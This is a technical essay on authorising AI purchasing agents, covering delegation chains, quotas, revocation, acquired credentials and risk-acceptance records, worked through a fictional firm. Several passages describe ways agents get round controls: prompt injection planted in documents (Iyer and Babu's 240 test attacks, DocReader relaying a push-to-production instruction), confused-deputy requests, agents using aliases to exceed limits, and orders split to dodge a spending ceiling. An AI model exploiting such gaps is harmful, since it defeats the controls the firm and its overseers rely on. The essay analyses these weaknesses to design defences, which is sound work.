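OpenFGA's task-based method avoids most standing permissions. The agent starts with no permissions, and the application writes tuples for what one task requires and deletes them when the task ends. Agent A might receive the right to order from Cedar while it replaces the envelopes, then lose it an hour later. Someone has to decide what each task needs, and if the clean-up fails, the permission stays in place unless the tuple has an expiry time. OpenFGA also lets a user choose "always allow this", which creates a lasting permission for all the agent's tasks.

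### What open-world reasoning gets wrong

An OWL reasoner would handle the second and third Ericsson rules badly, because both contain a "not" and the reasoner treats unrecorded facts as unknown. The second rule requires that no exception exists, which the reasoner could conclude only if the graph ruled one out. Clerks record exceptions but not their absence, so the rule would never apply and agent A would receive no default permissions. The third rule would likewise reject Alder until somebody stated that Alder is not a wildcard.

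Requirements can cause a more dangerous error. Suppose the ontology states that every order above €200 has a confirmation from a manager, and the graph contains a €350 order with no confirmation. An OWL reasoner treats the statement as a fact and infers that an unrecorded confirmation exists, whereas a person would read it as a test that the order fails. If the enforcement point uses the reasoner to check whether someone has confirmed the order, the check can pass.

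Access rules often need exceptions that override earlier permissions, but adding facts in OWL never removes a conclusion. If the facts imply that agent A may order from Cedar, a later triple recording Cedar's suspension can't withdraw that permission. It can at most create a contradiction.

Closed-world checks fix these errors. The second rule then works, because the engine searches for an exception and grants the permission if it finds none. For the unconfirmed order, the firm could use SHACL, a W3C language for checking whether a graph contains the required data. The SHACL check would report the missing confirmation. OpenFGA is closed-world throughout. A check returns "false" if the relationship doesn't exist, and OpenFGA's *Direct Access* notes that every check fails if there are no tuples.

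A closed-world check still permits orders from Cedar if nobody has recorded its suspension. The firm can reduce this risk by replacing the exception with a positive requirement. Finance would record each month that Cedar is in good standing, and the rule would permit orders only if that month's record exists. A forgotten entry would then block orders from Cedar.

*A Standardized Ontology for Intent-Based Security Management in Autonomous Networks* (Abdelrazek, Ertas and Silva, 2026) applies the same approach to telecoms. It describes version 4.0.0 of the TM Forum ontology, which uses RDFS, a simpler language than OWL, to reduce computation. In the paper's worked example, software must stop an attack on a mobile base station within 50 milliseconds and may add at most 20 milliseconds of network delay. The query returns only countermeasures with a recorded delay, so the software can't choose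 one whose side effects nobody has entered. Packet inspection would stop the attack in 10 milliseconds but add 35 milliseconds of delay. The software instead throttles requests, which takes 30 milliseconds and adds 15 milliseconds of delay. The example is a walkthrough on paper and wasn't run on a network. Version 4.0.0 is also a slimmed-down model, so it may not include all of the earlier authorisation vocabulary.

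The firm can combine different kinds of reasoning. It can use an ontology to classify things, for example to infer that toner is an office supply, and then make the final decision with a closed-world query.

### When the agent acquires something new

All these methods assume that the graph describes what the agent can use, but the agent's own actions can change what it can use. Suppose Alder sells a €40 "business service" through its ordering tool, and agent A buys it. Grant G1 permits the purchase because Alder is on the supplier list, the price is below €200 and the quota isn't exhausted. Alder then sends agent A a login key. The key might only let the agent view past invoices, or let it buy €5,000 of furniture on credit.

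Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* that permission to acquire something shouldn't include permission to use whatever arrives. They reason that two purchases can have identical records, with the same buyer, price, order and receipt, yet return keys with different powers. A check based only on the record has to treat the purchases alike, so it will either allow the dangerous key or refuse the harmless one.

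They divide an acquisition into six events. Agent A proposes the purchase, and the system reserves the €40 and sends the order. When the key arrives, a broker (a program between the agent and its resources) puts it in quarantine, where agent A can't use it. The broker then queries Alder's system to find out what the key allows. A separate decision activates the key only after this check. Even then, agent A receives only a reference that works through the broker, not the key itself. If the response from Alder's system is missing or unclear, the broker must either treat the key as having the widest power consistent with the evidence or leave it in quarantine.

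Before activating a resource, the software checks the whole graph of what the agent already holds. A budget can't replace this check, because some resources are free. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, an agent uses four aliases to enrol four free workers when its limit is one. In another, the limits allow an agent to read sensitive data or publish to the outside world, but not both. Checking each power separately would approve both. Zhu and Wang therefore test a condition $\Phi$ on the graph $H$ with the new resource $e$ added, and activate the resource only if $\Phi(H \cup \{e\})$ is true.

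They require $\Phi$ to be downward closed:

$$\Phi(H_2) \wedge H_1 \preceq H_2 \Rightarrow \Phi(H_1)$$

Here $H_1 \preceq H_2$ means $H_1$ results from $H_2$ by removing resources or narrowing their powers. If a graph is acceptable, every reduced version is too, so revoking a key can't break a limit. "At most one credit account" meets this requirement, but "at least two working suppliers" doesn't, because removing a supplier can violate it. The firm would have to check that rule separately.

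Grants from the same issuer to the same controlling party share one set of limits while a given policy is in force. If the manager issued agent A a second mandate, A couldn't use it to open a second credit account. A refund doesn't free up room under the limits either. If Alder returned the €40 but left the key working, the key would still count against the limits until Alder's system confirmed that it no longer worked.

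Even after activation, the broker checks the current graph each time agent A uses the key and issues a permit for that one action. It checks the graph again when the action takes effect and uses up the permit in the same step. If the finance director suspends Alder between the two checks, the action fails.

Zhu and Wang prove eight safety properties of this design under eleven assumptions. They also tested a reference program on five kinds of resource, including login credentials and newly created agents. It accepted all 20 safe sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. A further test used Docker, which runs software in isolated containers. The broker created a container without starting it, inspected its settings, and inspected them again just before the start. Both safe cases completed, and none of the 16 unsafe cases caused an unauthorised start. The designers chose the cases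 and no language model took part, so the results are weak evidence of what agents would try to acquire in practice.

Zhu and Wang's method assumes that every new resource and every use of it passes through the broker, which would be the hardest assumption for the firm to meet. If Alder emails the key to a mailbox that agent A can read, the agent has the key before anyone can quarantine it. The broker also needs a trustworthy description of what the key can do, and an office-supplies company may not offer one. The method excludes suppliers that can't meet these conditions, so the firm would have to stop agent A from buying their services.

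## What happens to authority when one agent delegates to another?

So far agent A has done all the buying itself. Suppose it now needs a second agent, agent B, to reorder paper from Alder. The purchasing manager had barred agent A from delegating, so she signs a new version of mandate M that lets agent A issue sub-mandates but doesn't let the agents that receive them issue their own. A delegation chain is the sequence of mandates from the first principal to the agent that acts. Here it runs from the manager to agent A to agent B.

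Alder has never heard of agent B. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) say that an outsider in Alder's position should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the agent has permission for the action. They propose a signed credential that extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth. The credential can also list what the agent is unable to do. In one of their examples, a physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The agent can read only text, so it recommends a diagnosis without considering a specialist's video assessment. If the credential had listed that limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

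Their definition covers the step from a person to an agent. Agent B's authority depends on a further step, from one agent to another.

### Narrowing at every step

For that step, Racioppi requires attenuation, which means that a sub-mandate may narrow the authority it comes from but never widen it. A sub-mandate $M'$ issued under $M$ is valid only if

$$\Sigma' \subseteq \Sigma, \qquad \Gamma' \supseteq \Gamma, \qquad V' \subseteq V$$

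and the oversight class does not weaken. The scope $\Sigma$ and the validity window $V$ may only shrink, the conditions $\Gamma$ may only grow, and "confirm" may not become "auto".

Read literally, the first formula is too strict. It would require every grant in the sub-mandate to be an exact copy of one of agent A's grants, so agent A couldn't pass on a €100 limit when its own is €200. Racioppi presumably means that the new grants may allow only calls that the old ones allow. One way to write this is

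$$\forall g' \in \Sigma' \;\exists g \in \Sigma : \quad \tau' = \tau, \quad \Pi' \Rightarrow \Pi, \quad \kappa' \ge \kappa, \quad q' \le q$$

where the oversight classes run from "auto" through "confirm" to "forbid". Each new grant must have a counterpart in agent A's mandate for the same tool, with limits, oversight and a quota that are no stricter than its own.

Agent A drafts two sub-mandates for agent B:

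| | Agent A's mandate | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Alder, Birch or Cedar | Alder | Alder |
| Unattended orders | up to €200 | up to €100 | up to €350 |
| Orders that need confirmation | above €200, up to €500 | none | none |
| Unattended quota | €1,000 a month | €300 a month | €300 a month |
| Conditions | none | office hours only | office hours only |
| Validity | all of 2026 | November 2026 | November 2026 |

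The first draft is valid. The second fails because agent A may place a €250 order only after the manager confirms it, and agent B would place one without that confirmation. The supplier, quota, conditions and dates are all acceptable, so a check limited to those would miss the problem.

To confirm agent B's authority, the proxy has to verify every signature and every narrowing step back to the manager, because B's sub-mandate proves nothing by itself. This is why Racioppi treats the whole chain as the unit of authority. *AgentCap* (2026), a similar design based on tokens, adds rules about which types of agent may delegate to which. Under such rules, the firm could let agent A delegate to other purchasing agents but not to the travel-booking assistant.

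### Four quotas that add up to too much

Agent A now issues sub-mandates to four agents, each with a quota of €300 a month. Each sub-mandate passes the check because €300 is less than agent A's own quota of €1,000. Together the four agents can spend €1,200 a month. If the proxy counts agent A's own orders separately, the total could reach €2,200.

The other limits don't have this problem because they apply to one order at a time. If no agent may place an unattended order above €200, there will be no such order however many agents there are. A quota limits a sum, but attenuation compares each sub-mandate only with its parent, not its siblings, so $q_i \le Q$ for every $i$ does not imply $\sum_i q_i \le Q$. Racioppi lists the interaction of quotas and delegation as an open design point. Ibrahim and Li also don't claim that their relationship-based model has a general way of counting.

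One repair is to divide the money when agent A delegates:

$$q_A + \sum_i q_i \le Q$$

Here $q_A$ is the amount that agent A keeps for itself. Agent A could give four agents €250 each and keep nothing, or give three agents €300 each and keep €100. Afterwards, the enforcement point only has to track each agent's own spending. The drawback is that agent B may run out of paper and budget on the 20th while another agent's €250 sits unused.

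Somebody also has to keep a list of the quotas that agent A has handed out. The list must include sub-mandates that have ended. Otherwise, agent A could give agent B €250, revoke the sub-mandate once agent B had spent the money, and give the same €250 to another agent. Agent A shouldn't keep this list, because an attacker who hijacked agent A could falsify the entries.

Some convenient forms of delegation are unsafe for quotas. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting one program sign a narrower token for another without contacting the authorisation server. A server that receives an order can validate the chain of tokens it is given, but it can't tell from that chain what the first program has delegated to others.

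A second repair is a shared counter. The proxy charges each of agent B's orders to both agent B's quota and agent A's:

$$s_B + a \le 300 \quad \text{and} \quad s_A + a \le 1000$$

where $a$ is the new order, $s_B$ is what agent B has spent, and $s_A$ is everything that agent A and its sub-agents have spent. The four €300 quotas are now harmless, because the second test stops all spending at €1,000. They also leave less money idle than fixed shares do. However, three agents that spend their full €300 leave only €100 for the fourth. The proxy must also reach the counter and reserve the money before it releases each order, so purchasing stops whenever the counter is unavailable.

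*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a budget that the infrastructure tracks and the agents cannot renegotiate. It limits delegation depth, cumulative possible damage, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations of actions across domains, and computing cost. These six limits can only fall as work is delegated down the chain. That rule alone would still allow four quotas of €300, so the system would also have to add up what sibling agents do. The budget covers only a single session, but the manager's quota needs a counter that lasts all month.

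The simplest fix is to bar sub-mandates from authorising spending. Agent B could check prices and propose orders, but only agent A could place them. This would require only one spending counter and no sibling quotas, but agent A would have to evaluate agent B's proposals and handle every purchase.

For this firm I would choose the shared counter and keep the €300 quotas, because every order already passes through the same proxy. Dividing the money in advance is more practical between organisations that share no counter.

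### Tracing a permission back to a person

Ibrahim and Li examine how a firm can reuse its existing permissions for people when agents delegate. They distinguish six types of delegation. An agent may receive all of someone's authority or only part of it. The delegation may depend on a condition, expire at a set time, allow a fixed number of further delegations, or require several people to approve it.

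Their method leaves people's permissions unchanged and adds a second route for agents. For permission to view a document, the result is

$$\text{Viewers} = \text{People} \cup (\text{InScope} \cap \text{Delegated})$$

"People" contains the human viewers. "InScope" contains the agents with an active session in the document's part of the organisation. "Delegated" contains the agents that a human viewer has authorised, directly or through other agents.

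Ibrahim and Li prove that if an agent has a permission on an object, there is a human for whom three things are true:

1. The human has that permission on the object.
2. An unbroken chain of currently valid delegations leads from the human to the agent.
3. The agent has an active session in a compatible scope.

The proof depends on keeping agents and humans as separate types. An agent can't be in the set "People", so it must have entered through the second route, which requires both a session and a delegation chain.

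The theorem shows where an agent's authority comes from, but not that the authority narrows with each delegation. Ibrahim and Li leave formalising this narrowing to future work, because what counts as narrower differs between domains. Their general formula also uses the same delegation links for every permission. In their coding example, a planning agent lets one agent, DocReader, read documents and another, Copilot, change code. If the person they act for can read and edit the documents, the link to DocReader needs a condition that restricts that agent to reading.

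They tested the method on synthetic permission data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 tuples. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds in every scenario. The mean time was up to 2.2 times that of the same system without agents, compared with 1.32 times for the median, so a minority of checks were much slower. The generated chains had at most two hops beyond the first agent, so the tests provide little evidence about longer chains.

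### A signed record of each hop

Ibrahim and Li assume one central authorisation graph that every enforcement point can consult. Alder has no access to the firm's graph, so agent B has to bring evidence with it. The July 2026 IETF draft by Liu and colleagues describes how it could get that evidence:

1. Agent A sends the authorisation server its own token, agent B's identifier, the proposed limits and a signature over the record of the delegation.
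2. The server checks agent A's token and signature, checks agent B's identity, and confirms that the new limits fall within the old ones.
3. The server adds its own signature and issues a token to agent B.
4. Alder's system checks the recorded chain when agent B places an order.

The July draft combines existing proposals and defines no new mechanism. It takes the format of the chain from a companion draft published in June, *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Both are individual drafts, not standards.

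The June draft requires the server to sign each record but makes agent A's signature optional. That signature is worth including because, with both signatures, the server can't invent a delegation and agent A can't later deny one. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) supports requiring the delegating agent's consent. It compares three ways of recording links between agents run by different organisations. In two, only the receiving side authorises the link, so someone who stole the receiver's key could forge one. The third prevents this by also requiring the delegating side to sign.

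One rule in the June draft appears to be wrong as printed. The chain lists the newest record first. If agent A delegates to agent B, and agent B to agent C, record 0 is "B to C" and record 1 is "A to B". The draft requires the delegator in record 1 to equal the recipient in record 0, which compares A with C and rejects a valid chain. The rule should compare the recipient in record 1 with the delegator in record 0, since both are B.

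The comparison of limits is weaker than it looks. Alder's server must check that the token's scope, OAuth's broad category of access, has not widened. Checking the detailed policy is only recommended, even though the July draft makes scopes optional and puts limits such as €200 in the policy. Policies written in an expressive language such as Rego can be impossible to compare automatically, so Liu and colleagues let the receiving server rely on the authorisation server's signature instead. Racioppi's numeric ranges, by contrast, are easy to compare.

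The June draft recommends a maximum of five hops. Each record adds 500 to 1,000 bytes to the token, and five could take up more than half of the 8 KB that many web servers accept in a request header. Alder can also see from a full chain which agents took part, and that may reveal how the firm organises its purchasing. The July draft suggests considering a summary, but Alder could not use one to check the individual steps. The June draft does not cover chains that split and meet again at the same agent.

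### The confused deputy

In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a computer's billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. Hardy called this the confused deputy problem, in which someone induces a party with wider authority to use it on their behalf.

Agent A could be such a deputy. The travel-booking assistant has no authority to buy supplies, but it can ask agent A to buy a €180 headset from Alder. The order fits grant G1, so the proxy permits it, and the log shows an ordinary purchase by agent A. Longer chains make such requests harder to recognise. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how one agent summarises a task, and the next receives only part of the description, then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the program but not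 the user.

A recorded chain lets the decision point take the requester's authority into account as well as agent A's. *Bounded Agents* calculates the scope at each hop as

$$S(p_i) = S(p_{i-1}) \sqcap S_{\text{role}}(p_i)$$

which is the overlap between the scope of the previous party in the chain and the scope of the next agent's role. If the travel assistant counts as the previous party, its scope contains no office supplies, so the overlap is empty and the order fails.

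The same calculation would reject the office assistant's request for toner, because the assistant may ask for toner but has no authority to buy it. The firm therefore has to record the right to request separately from the right to buy. For example, it could let office staff request up to €200 of stationery and let other agents request nothing. The chain identifies who asked, but somebody still has to decide what each person or agent may request.

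Ibrahim and Li's theorem allows a confused deputy because it does not require the session to serve the human whose permission is checked. Suppose the finance director and the office assistant have both delegated to the same agent, and only the director may view the payroll. The agent has an active session in the finance department's scope and is working on a request from the assistant. The check passes because the director has permission, she has delegated to the agent, and the session is active. The agent can therefore read the payroll while working on the assistant's request. The firm could prevent this by recording whom each session serves and checking that this person holds the permission and has delegated to the agent.

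Even a perfect record of delegations can't stop an agent from delegating for a bad reason. In Ibrahim and Li's coding example, a malicious document contains an instruction for DocReader to push the firm's code to production, and the system refuses because DocReader has no access to the code. But DocReader could repeat the instruction in its summary to the planning agent, which might then assign the job to Copilot through a chain of genuine delegations.

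A person can also be the deputy. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) describes a reviewer who approves a harmful policy that an agent has drafted, giving the policy an authority that the agent lacks. The manager is in a similar position when she confirms a €350 order based on a misleading description.

### Why ODRL cannot limit re-delegation

Lee and Lee explain why the firm cannot express its delegation limits in the same ODRL policy as its other rules. ODRL's nearest terms are "grant use", "distribute" and "next policy", which sets the terms for a later recipient. All three are for cases where the asset moves to a third party. When agent B orders through the firm's Alder account, the account stays where it is and another agent acts on it. No ODRL term limits how far such authority may pass or how much of it a sub-agent may receive.

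Lee and Lee propose an extension in which the data owner sets a ceiling on what any sub-agent may do. Their example is a certificate of origin, a trade document that contains public facts, commercial quantities and the identities of the companies involved. The main agent may read the public facts and quantities for customs clearance. A sub-agent may read only the public facts, for the same purpose. It inherits every duty and may not delegate further. A sub-agent may therefore check the customs code but not look up the buyer's identity.

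This lets the owner limit how much authority an agent passes on. With an ordinary delegation token, the holder decides. Alder could use a ceiling to let agent A see the firm's negotiated prices but hide them from A's sub-agents. A sub-agent would present signed proof of its identity and ancestry, and the decision point would count the signatures to find its depth, then look up the rights for that depth in the agreement.

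The ceiling applies only to what a sub-agent requests from the decision point, so agent A could read the prices itself and paste them into agent B's instructions. Lee and Lee acknowledge this leak. They have not tested this part of their design.

### Revoking authority along a chain

If the manager revokes mandate M, agent B should lose its authority even if nobody has revoked its sub-mandate. *Mandato* does this by checking the whole delegation chain at every call. The remaining delay is the time the revocation takes to reach each enforcement point.

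If every enforcement point receives revocations directly from the manager, the ten-minute limit on the age of its list applies to agent B too, however long the chain is. If each organisation instead relies on the previous one's stored answer, the delays add up, so three stored answers, each up to ten minutes old, could let agent B keep ordering for half an hour.

*AgentCap* avoids this by checking every hop for revocation, from the last agent back to the root, and never relying on a stored validation result. This reduces availability, because the check needs current information about each hop.

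Revocation is also safer than editing a parent mandate. *AgentCap* compares each delegation with a snapshot of the parent's limits taken when the delegation was made. If the manager cut agent A's limit from €200 to €50, agent B's €100 limit would still pass. She should revoke the old mandate and issue a new one, so that agent A has to delegate again.

Short-lived tokens help when a supplier misses a revocation. The June draft by Liu and colleagues recommends lifetimes of 5 to 15 minutes. It also invalidates any chain that contains a revoked agent. If the IT department withdraws agent B's identity after a theft, agent B and all the agents below it lose their authority, but agent A's other sub-agents keep theirs. Lee and Lee's design is less precise because revoking the agreement ends the whole chain, and removing one sub-agent means amending the contract.

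Some agents receive authority from more than one source. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that revokes individual links and lets a shared agent keep its access while at least one independent path remains valid. If agent B also works for the facilities manager, it can continue that work after the purchasing manager revokes mandate M. If both paths led back to mandate M, they would not be independent, and revoking it would end both.

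In Ibrahim and Li's model, an agent loses a permission only when no human meets all three conditions of the theorem. If the finance director has delegated the same access, the agent keeps it after the purchasing manager revokes her delegation. The firm would need to search for other valid delegation paths before telling her that the agent no longer has access.

*Mandato* covers only a single authority and leaves revocation across organisations as an open problem. Until there is a common method, the firm can set the maximum age of revocation data according to the possible harm, perhaps one minute for orders and an hour for price checks. It can also issue sub-mandates that last a day, so that a supplier who never hears of a revocation stops accepting orders by the next morning.

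## How can harms and accepted risks be tied to permissions?

The firm has to record what harm each permission can do before it can set the maximum age of revocation data by possible harm. Its graph links grant G1 to one harm, wasted spending, and to the finance director's acceptance of it. The graph doesn't yet show how much waste she accepted, or what happens to her decision if the purchasing manager changes the grant.

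### From hazard to remaining risk

In everyday speech, "risk" can mean a badly designed tool, a mistaken order or the money lost on it. The model needs a separate entity for each because they connect to different parts of the graph. The example in the table is order 17, for €180 of toner, with the assumption that the cartridges fit none of the firm's printers.

| Entity | Meaning | Example | Linked to |
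|---|---|---|---|
| hazard | a condition that could lead to harm | the ordering tool doesn't check whether toner fits | ordering tool |
| event | something that happens because of the hazard | agent A orders the wrong toner | order 17 |
| consequence | a result of the event | the firm pays Alder €180 for cartridges it can't use | order 17 |
| harm | a consequence that is bad for a particular party | wasted spending | grant G1 |
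| affected party | whoever suffers the harm | the firm | wasted spending |
| control | a measure that prevents the event or limits the harm | the €200 ceiling and the €1,000 quota | grant G1 |
| remaining risk | what could still go wrong with the controls in place | up to €1,000 of waste a month | grant G1, acceptance R |

The €180 is a loss to the firm but a sale for Alder, so each harm needs a link to the party that suffers it.

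The hazard should be linked to the ordering tool because every agent that uses the tool faces it. The remaining risk depends on the terms of the grant, so it should be linked there. Agent A uses the same tool under G1 and G2, but under G2 the manager sees each order and may notice the wrong cartridge. Controls also need links to what they act on. A list of compatible cartridges would prevent the mistaken order, while a right to return unopened toner would only reduce the loss.

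*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) similarly separates the likelihood of a threat, its impact, the active controls and the remaining exposure. It uses risk to rank actions that the rules already allow and to decide which need review, but never to relax a hard limit. Under that principle, agent A couldn't place a €620 order even if there were strong evidence that it rarely makes mistakes.

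### A risk level for each tool

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, attach risk to the tool. Their software hides a risky tool from the agent until the agent needs it and has authorisation to use it. Each tool has a contract

$$t = (d, R, E, c, \rho, \alpha)$$

where $d$ describes the tool, $R$ lists the facts that must hold before the agent can use it, $E$ lists the facts that its use makes true, and $c$ is its cost. The risk level $\rho$ is low, medium or high, and $\alpha$ lists the authorisations that must be on record before the agent may see a medium- or high-risk tool.

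Reading and searching are low-risk. Changes that a user can reverse are medium-risk. Actions are high-risk if they cannot be reversed, are visible to outsiders or transfer money, so "place order" would be high-risk. Its contract might require a priced basket in $R$ and a valid mandate in $\alpha$.

At each step, the software looks for the best sequence of tools $\pi$ from the present facts to the goal. It chooses the sequence with the lowest score:

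$$\mathrm{score}(\pi) = \sum_{t_i \in \pi} c_i + \lambda \sum_{t_i \in \pi} \mathrm{risk}(\rho_i)$$

Low, medium and high risk count as 0, 1 and 4, and the operator sets $\lambda$, the weight on risk, higher for a more cautious agent. Suppose agent A can get toner by placing an order, which is one high-risk step, or by checking the stock cupboard and reserving a cartridge, which are two low-risk steps. If each step adds 1 to the score and $\lambda = 2$, ordering scores $1 + 2 \times 4 = 9$ and using the cupboard scores $2 + 2 \times 0 = 2$. The agent chooses the lower score, so it uses the cupboard. With $\lambda = 0$, the scores would be 1 and 2, so it would place the order.

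The software then shows the agent the next tools in the chosen sequence, except risky ones that lack an authorisation. If no tools remain, it shows a tool that can obtain the missing authorisation, such as a confirmation step. If no trusted tool can supply the authorisation, the software stops and requests outside help.

Iyer and Babu tested this on simulated calendar, email and file tasks with 100 tools. Of the 182 tasks, 102 were ordinary and 80 made a risky tool look useful before the agent had authorisation for it. For each of those 80, they planted a malicious instruction in the content that the agent read, in three different wordings, which gave 240 attacks. The agent was a simple program that obeyed the instruction whenever it could see the tool. It completed every task under all the methods in this table:

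| Which tools the agent sees | Risky tools visible per step | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| all tools | 26.00 | 100% |
| the ten closest keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% |
| tools whose preconditions hold | 1.51 | 75% |
| the next tools on the shortest path | 0.20 | 25% |
| the full method, with $\lambda = 2$ | 0.18 | 0% |

They repeated the comparison between the last two methods with seven language models, including Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's Nova Pro. Every model made the risky call in 25% of attacks under the shortest-path method and in none under the full method.

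The uniform 25% reflects how Iyer and Babu built the test, since 20 of the 80 tasks contained a risky shortcut. The zero follows almost by definition, because an agent can't call a tool that the system withholds. When attackers could forge the authorisation facts, the success rate returned to 25%. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 lowered completion to 89%, because the software favoured shortcuts that it then had to block.

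The benchmark also defines "authorisation" broadly, since the tool that reads an email can itself establish the fact "deletion approved". Iyer and Babu assume that such facts come from verified metadata or an explicit user action, but a firm that copied the contract would have to check that somebody had approved the deletion.

A single level per tool is too coarse for agent A. Ordering €40 of paper and ordering a €480 desk are both "high", although only the desk needs confirmation. The firm could split the tool into two versions with different price limits, one for each grant. Even then, an authorised tool could still receive bad details, so the wrong toner would still arrive. Iyer and Babu also acknowledge that their levels miss dangers that arise only from a sequence of calls.

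### Acceptance as a record

Since some risk remains, somebody has to decide whether the firm will live with it. In safety engineering, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains, the risk owner either accepts the remaining risk or devotes more resources to reducing it. The finance director could, for example, pay a clerk to compile the list of compatible cartridges. If she decides to accept the risk, acceptance R needs six fields:

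| Field | Acceptance R |
|---|---|
| accepter | the finance director |
| stated risk | wasted spending on unattended orders |
| limit | €1,000 a month |
| scope | agent A, under grant G1 |
| expiry date | 31 December 2026 |
| evidence | a three-month trial of agent A's present configuration |

If the purchasing manager accepted the risk instead, the person who wants a larger quota would also decide whether the firm can afford the losses. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), written for US federal agencies, reserves acceptance for a senior "authorizing official", who can't delegate the decision. It also requires the decision to include its terms, either an end date or a renewal schedule, and any events that trigger a review. Replacing agent A's model should trigger a review, because the trial tested the old model.

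The evidence field matters most when something goes wrong. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) warns that an executive may accept a risk from a summary, while an operator later encounters the same risk as an ambiguous system state. Suppose the director accepts "occasional wrong orders", and one Monday a clerk finds twelve unwanted parcels from Cedar. If acceptance R links to the trial, the clerk can see that agent A made about three mistakes a month, so twelve in a day is not the risk the director accepted. The paper also recommends that the firm record what would invalidate the acceptance and what staff can do if the risk materialises.

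NIST's *OSCAL Assessment Layer* already defines a machine-readable format for part of this. The file tracks a system's known weaknesses and the plans to fix them, and it records the acceptance of a risk in that risk's entry. Each file concerns a particular system, so the firm would have to add the link between the risk and grant G1.

### When the quota outgrows the acceptance

In June, the purchasing manager raises the unattended quota from €1,000 to €3,000 a month. She has the authority, her signature is valid, and the proxy applies the new figure. But the director accepted only €1,000 of waste, so nobody has accepted the other €2,000.

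A SPARQL query can find the gap. It lists every grant that carries a risk for which there is no current and sufficiently large acceptance:

```
SELECT ?grant ?harm ?quota
WHERE {
  ?grant ex:carriesRiskOf ?harm ;
         ex:monthlyQuota  ?quota .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS {
    ?acceptance ex:covers       ?harm ;
                ex:appliesTo    ?grant ;
                ex:monthlyLimit ?limit ;
                ex:expires      ?end .
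    FILTER (?limit >= ?quota && ?end >= NOW())
  }
}
```

With the old quota, the query doesn't return G1, because the accepted loss of €1,000 covers the €1,000 quota. With the new quota, it returns G1, the risk of wasted spending and the amount of €3,000. It would also return G1 if the acceptance had expired or never been made. The manager can confirm a mistaken order, so G2 may carry the same risk. If somebody records that it does, the query returns G2 as well, because acceptance R doesn't cover that grant.

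The firm should run the query before a new mandate takes effect. It could reject the mandate outright, but then agent A couldn't buy paper until the director had answered. A gentler rule is to apply the smaller of the two figures:

$$q_{\text{effective}} = \min(3000,\ 1000) = 1000$$

Agent A continues as before, and the extra €2,000 becomes available once the director accepts it. Without an acceptance, the effective quota is zero.

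The comparison works because the quota caps how much agent A can waste on unattended orders. It doesn't cap every loss those orders can cause. A leaking €60 cartridge could ruin a €2,000 printer, so equipment damage has to be a separate harm with its own limit.

Separate acceptances can also add up to more than anyone intended. Suppose the firm has five purchasing agents and the director has signed a €1,000 acceptance for each. The query reports no problem, although the firm could waste €5,000 a month. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds the same weakness among developers of the most advanced AI systems, who tend, in their safety frameworks, to decide whether each risk is acceptable but not whether the total is. For high-risk systems, Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk to be acceptable, as *On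 the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) explains.

For wasted money, the firm can record an overall limit and compare it with the sum of the amounts it has accepted. Wasted toner and a leaked address have no common unit, so a person has to judge the overall risk.

### Risks that fall on other people

Suppose agent A orders a €190 chair for an employee who works from home, and gives Birch her address. If intruders then break into Birch's systems, the employee suffers the harm. She didn't issue the mandate, and she may not know that an agent placed the order.

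Under NIST's framework, the authorising official must weigh risks to individuals and other organisations as well as to the official's own organisation. That makes the official answerable for the decision to run the system, but it doesn't mean the people at risk have agreed to anything. Likewise, the finance director can decide that the firm will go ahead despite the risk to the employee, but she can't accept that risk on the employee's behalf as she accepts the loss of the firm's money.

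van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, discuss robots that keep learning after their release. They argue that the risk left after every available safeguard may still be unacceptable to society. On their account, a remaining risk is acceptable only if it is limited and justified and its assessment remains open to revision. They also point out that somebody has to choose the values by which a system operates, and that this authority may not represent everyone, because universal participation is impracticable.

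A firm can use the graph to avoid overlooking the question of who has the right to impose a risk, though the graph can't settle it. Because each harm is already linked to the affected party, a query can list the acceptances in which that party is outside the accepter's organisation or is an individual employee. For those, the firm could require a second record that gives the justification and states whether the affected party was notified, agreed or had a way to object. In the chair example, agent A could offer delivery to the office until the employee agrees to share her address. The director's acceptance of the risk doesn't settle whether the firm is liable to compensate her if her address leaks.

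### Harm from permitted steps

Cedar sells a shelving system in six sections at €150 each. Agent A orders one section a day from Monday to Saturday. Every order is below €200, Cedar is an approved supplier, and the total of €900 is within the monthly quota, so the proxy permits all six. If agent A had ordered the whole system at once, the proxy would have refused the order.

The loss is within the €1,000 the director accepted, so the query on acceptances returns no violation. But the orders still defeat the purpose of the €500 ceiling, which was to keep agent A from making large purchases. This can happen without bad intent, for instance if the agent treats each shelf as a separate task.

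Several designs make permission for an action depend on what has already happened. *Sapien* (2026) gives the example of the instruction "refund the person who sent me money last week". A policy that only listed permitted tools would let the agent send any sum to anyone. Sapien's policy requires the agent to look up the week's transactions first, then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in them.

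For the shelves, the manager could add a rolling limit. An unattended order of amount $a$ would go ahead only if

$$s_7 + a \le 500$$

where $s_7$ is the unattended spending with the same supplier over the past seven days. The first three sections come to €450. The fourth would bring the total to €600, so the proxy would ask the manager. The rule is crude, because agent A could still buy a section every three days. A week in which it needs €190 of toner, €180 of paper and €150 of envelopes from the same supplier would also trigger a needless question.

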